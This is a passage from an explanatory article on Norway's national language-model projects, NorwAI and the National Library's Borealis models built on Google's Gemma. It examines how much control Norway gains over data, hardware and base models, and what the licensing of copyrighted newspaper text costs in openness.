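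Agenda Kaupang's *Fra ord til økosystem* (2025), a consultancy report for the digitalisation ministry, found that Norwegian businesses and agencies were in the meantime overwhelmingly using foreign models on foreign cloud services. Norwegian models seemed to be little used in practice, apart from the National Library's version of Whisper, a speech-to-text program. The consultants interviewed only a small share of the organisations that use AI, so they could have missed some use of Norwegian models. Simula helped write the report, but Pettersen, who had just joined its centre SimulaMet, is not named as a contributor.

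### Is it worth the trouble?

NorwAI's own users raised the most direct objection. Gulla reported that feedback on the models released in 2024 was generally positive, but several organisations had found that the models could not generally replace the large international ones. He added that replacing them had never been the intention. However, NorwAI's account of Thaulow's 2023 speech described a model "which would compete with foreign ones".

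In NorwAI's *A new NorLLM roadmap*, from September 2025, Gulla said the centre was slowly moving from pretraining general models to fine-tuning models for particular fields, such as construction, health and finance. It was still making one more general model, by continuing the pretraining of Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI. Gulla wanted this model to be free of copyrighted text, because some of the data used to train the earlier models had turned out less clean than NorwAI had hoped.

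Thaulow, by then chair of NorwAI's board, and Gulla defended the new course in February 2026. Two researchers at the Norwegian Computing Center, Tellef Raabe and Aksel Sterri, had proposed a national agency to test the foreign models that Norway increasingly relies on. In *Norway Shouldn't Just Test AI Models*, Thaulow and Gulla agreed that Norway should test them but said it must build models too. Their main example is a health model that NorwAI is developing with the regional health authority in central Norway. They argue that OpenAI or Google could not make such a model, because it requires Norwegian patient records and close work with clinicians. They also argue that people who have never trained a model will not fully understand how one fails, and so will be worse at testing.

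The point about patient records is the stronger of the two. Hospitals cannot simply hand their records to a foreign company, and a model that has never seen Norwegian clinical notes may well misread them. Thaulow and Gulla claim that a large general model "can never replace" a specialised one, but this doesn't follow, because a hospital could also give a general model the relevant documents along with each question. They offer no test results, and NorwAI's roadmap mentions only "early experiments" with Schibsted in which small fine-tuned models did about as well as much larger ones. Settling this would require comparing specialised models with the best current foreign models on real clinical tasks.

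In 2023, building a Norwegian language model meant training one from scratch. In 2026 it mostly means adapting an open foreign model, which is cheaper and gives better results but leaves Norway dependent on whoever releases the next open model.

### From a NORA plan to Borealis

NORA's documented part in this history is small. When Aakre wrote about the Oslo developers' models in March 2024, the developers were planning a national infrastructure with others in NORA's network. The government later adopted a similar goal for 2030, with models trained on Norwegian and Sami text, enough compute and an organisation to manage access. It is unclear whether the earlier plan influenced this goal. The money came through the National Library and Sigma2 because the research billion was not meant for infrastructure.

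The library released its first Borealis models in May 2026. They were fine-tuned versions of Google's open Gemma 3, in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Newspapers contributed only about 10,000 training exercises in writing headlines and opening paragraphs. The National Library of Norway (2026) reported good results on Norwegian knowledge and grammar, but the original Gemma remained strong on several general tests, and the Oslo group's NorMistral did well on some Sami and translation tasks.

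Borealis 2.0 followed on 10 August. According to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*, its developers were the first to use copyrighted newspaper text in both the basic training and the fine-tuning of models for Bokmål and Nynorsk. They trained and tested Borealis on Olivia and LUMI. Sigma2's *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026) concedes that the Norwegian models cannot match the largest foreign ones in size, but argues that a model refined for a well-defined field can outperform them there.

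A larger version came out as a preview on 21 August. It is based on Google's Gemma 4 and has 26 billion parameters, but it runs faster than its size suggests because it uses only about 4 billion of them for each token. NbAiLab warns that the preview may invent facts and follow harmful instructions, and says nobody should use it where mistakes would be serious.

### What Norway controls, and what it does not

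At the launch, the library's IT director, Wilfred Østgulen, said Norway had to start from Google's models to have any chance. In *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles*, a commentary in the trade paper Computerworld, Nygård-Hansen (2026) calls Borealis an important step but a long way from real digital sovereignty.

Norway has gained the most control over the Norwegian text and over where the models run. The library chooses what goes into the additional training and publishes word counts for every source and language, information that ChatGPT users cannot get from OpenAI. A municipality or hospital can adapt a Borealis model and run it on its own equipment, so sensitive documents stay in-house. Nygård-Hansen ran the 4-billion-parameter version on an ordinary laptop. The existing Borealis models would keep working even if Google stopped releasing open models.

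They would also start to age, and only Google can decide whether to release a Gemma 5. Norway did not choose the text Google used for the original training, so further training on Norwegian text has to counteract any foreign assumptions in the parameters. The library could switch to another open model, such as one from Mistral AI, but would then depend on another company. The hardware is also foreign. LUMI is in Finland and uses processors from the American company AMD.

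Paying for newspaper text has also made the models less open. Velldal told Aakre in 2024 that Norway needed models "free of restrictions", and his group's licence lets almost anyone use its models for almost any purpose. But users of Borealis 2.0 may not try to recreate the training texts or build services whose main purpose is to provide access to the licensed articles. These limits are modest, and publishers are unlikely to have agreed without them. Still, a national model trained on the best available Norwegian text can't be completely free of restrictions, at least while that text is under copyright.

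Teigland suggests that the Nordic countries share the work. Sweden and Denmark have their own model projects, which have mostly run in parallel with Norway's, and New Nordics AI now runs a network meant to connect such efforts. Danish and Swedish are so similar to Norwegian that a model can apply some of what it learns in one language to the others, which is why the Mímir researchers included both. A joint Nordic base model would give the region more say over the original training, which Norway now leaves to Google. The model would still be small compared with those of the largest companies, and the governments would have to agree on who pays for it.
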